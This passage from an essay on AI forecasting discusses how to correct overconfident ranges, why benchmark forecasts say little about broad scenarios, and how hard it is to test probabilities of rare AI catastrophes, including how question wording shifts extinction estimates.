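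The correction also doesn't suit every kind of weight. The panel and the economists' survey asked which scenario would come closest, so their weights need no catch-all. If the three cases represent points in a distribution, the insurer should check the distribution's spread and widen it if it is too narrow.

### Yearly results and rare catastrophes

Forecasters of test scores, company revenue and other figures that appear every year can base their ranges on the errors in earlier forecasts of the same kind, so they don't need a correction taken from other kinds of forecasts. Past results support this method for energy prices and oil production, and the surprises in AI since 2022 suggest that narrow ranges are risky for AI forecasts too.

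The evidence for raising every AI forecast is weaker, since forecasters in the 2025 survey overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others. A correction in one direction should be based on a long record for the same measure.

Even perfectly correcting forecasts of test scores might not improve the probabilities assigned to broad scenarios. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans. One may think the tests measure most of what matters, while the other thinks they miss abilities needed for real work. Scoring their test forecasts would not show which view was right.

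Probabilities for rare catastrophes are even harder to test. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in mid-2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the first estimate by only 1.1 to 1, and a century without one by about 2.5 to 1. AI would also have changed so much by then that the early years might be poor evidence about the later ones. The 2022 tournament showed that forecasters' accuracy on other questions is little help in choosing between such estimates.

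The wording of a question can greatly change the answer when probabilities are this small. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Readers cannot determine which is closer to the truth by applying an ordinary correction for overconfidence, such as changing 90% to 80%.

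The institute also asked the panel about losses from cybercrime and about a less deadly AI disaster. Smaller harms like these may happen often enough to test forecasts of them. If they became much more common than forecasters expected, that would be a reason to reconsider the risk of a catastrophe, but how much to raise the estimate would depend on whether the same failures could cause both. For instance, online fraud might rise because criminals have cheaper tools, which would be little evidence that people could lose control of an AI system.
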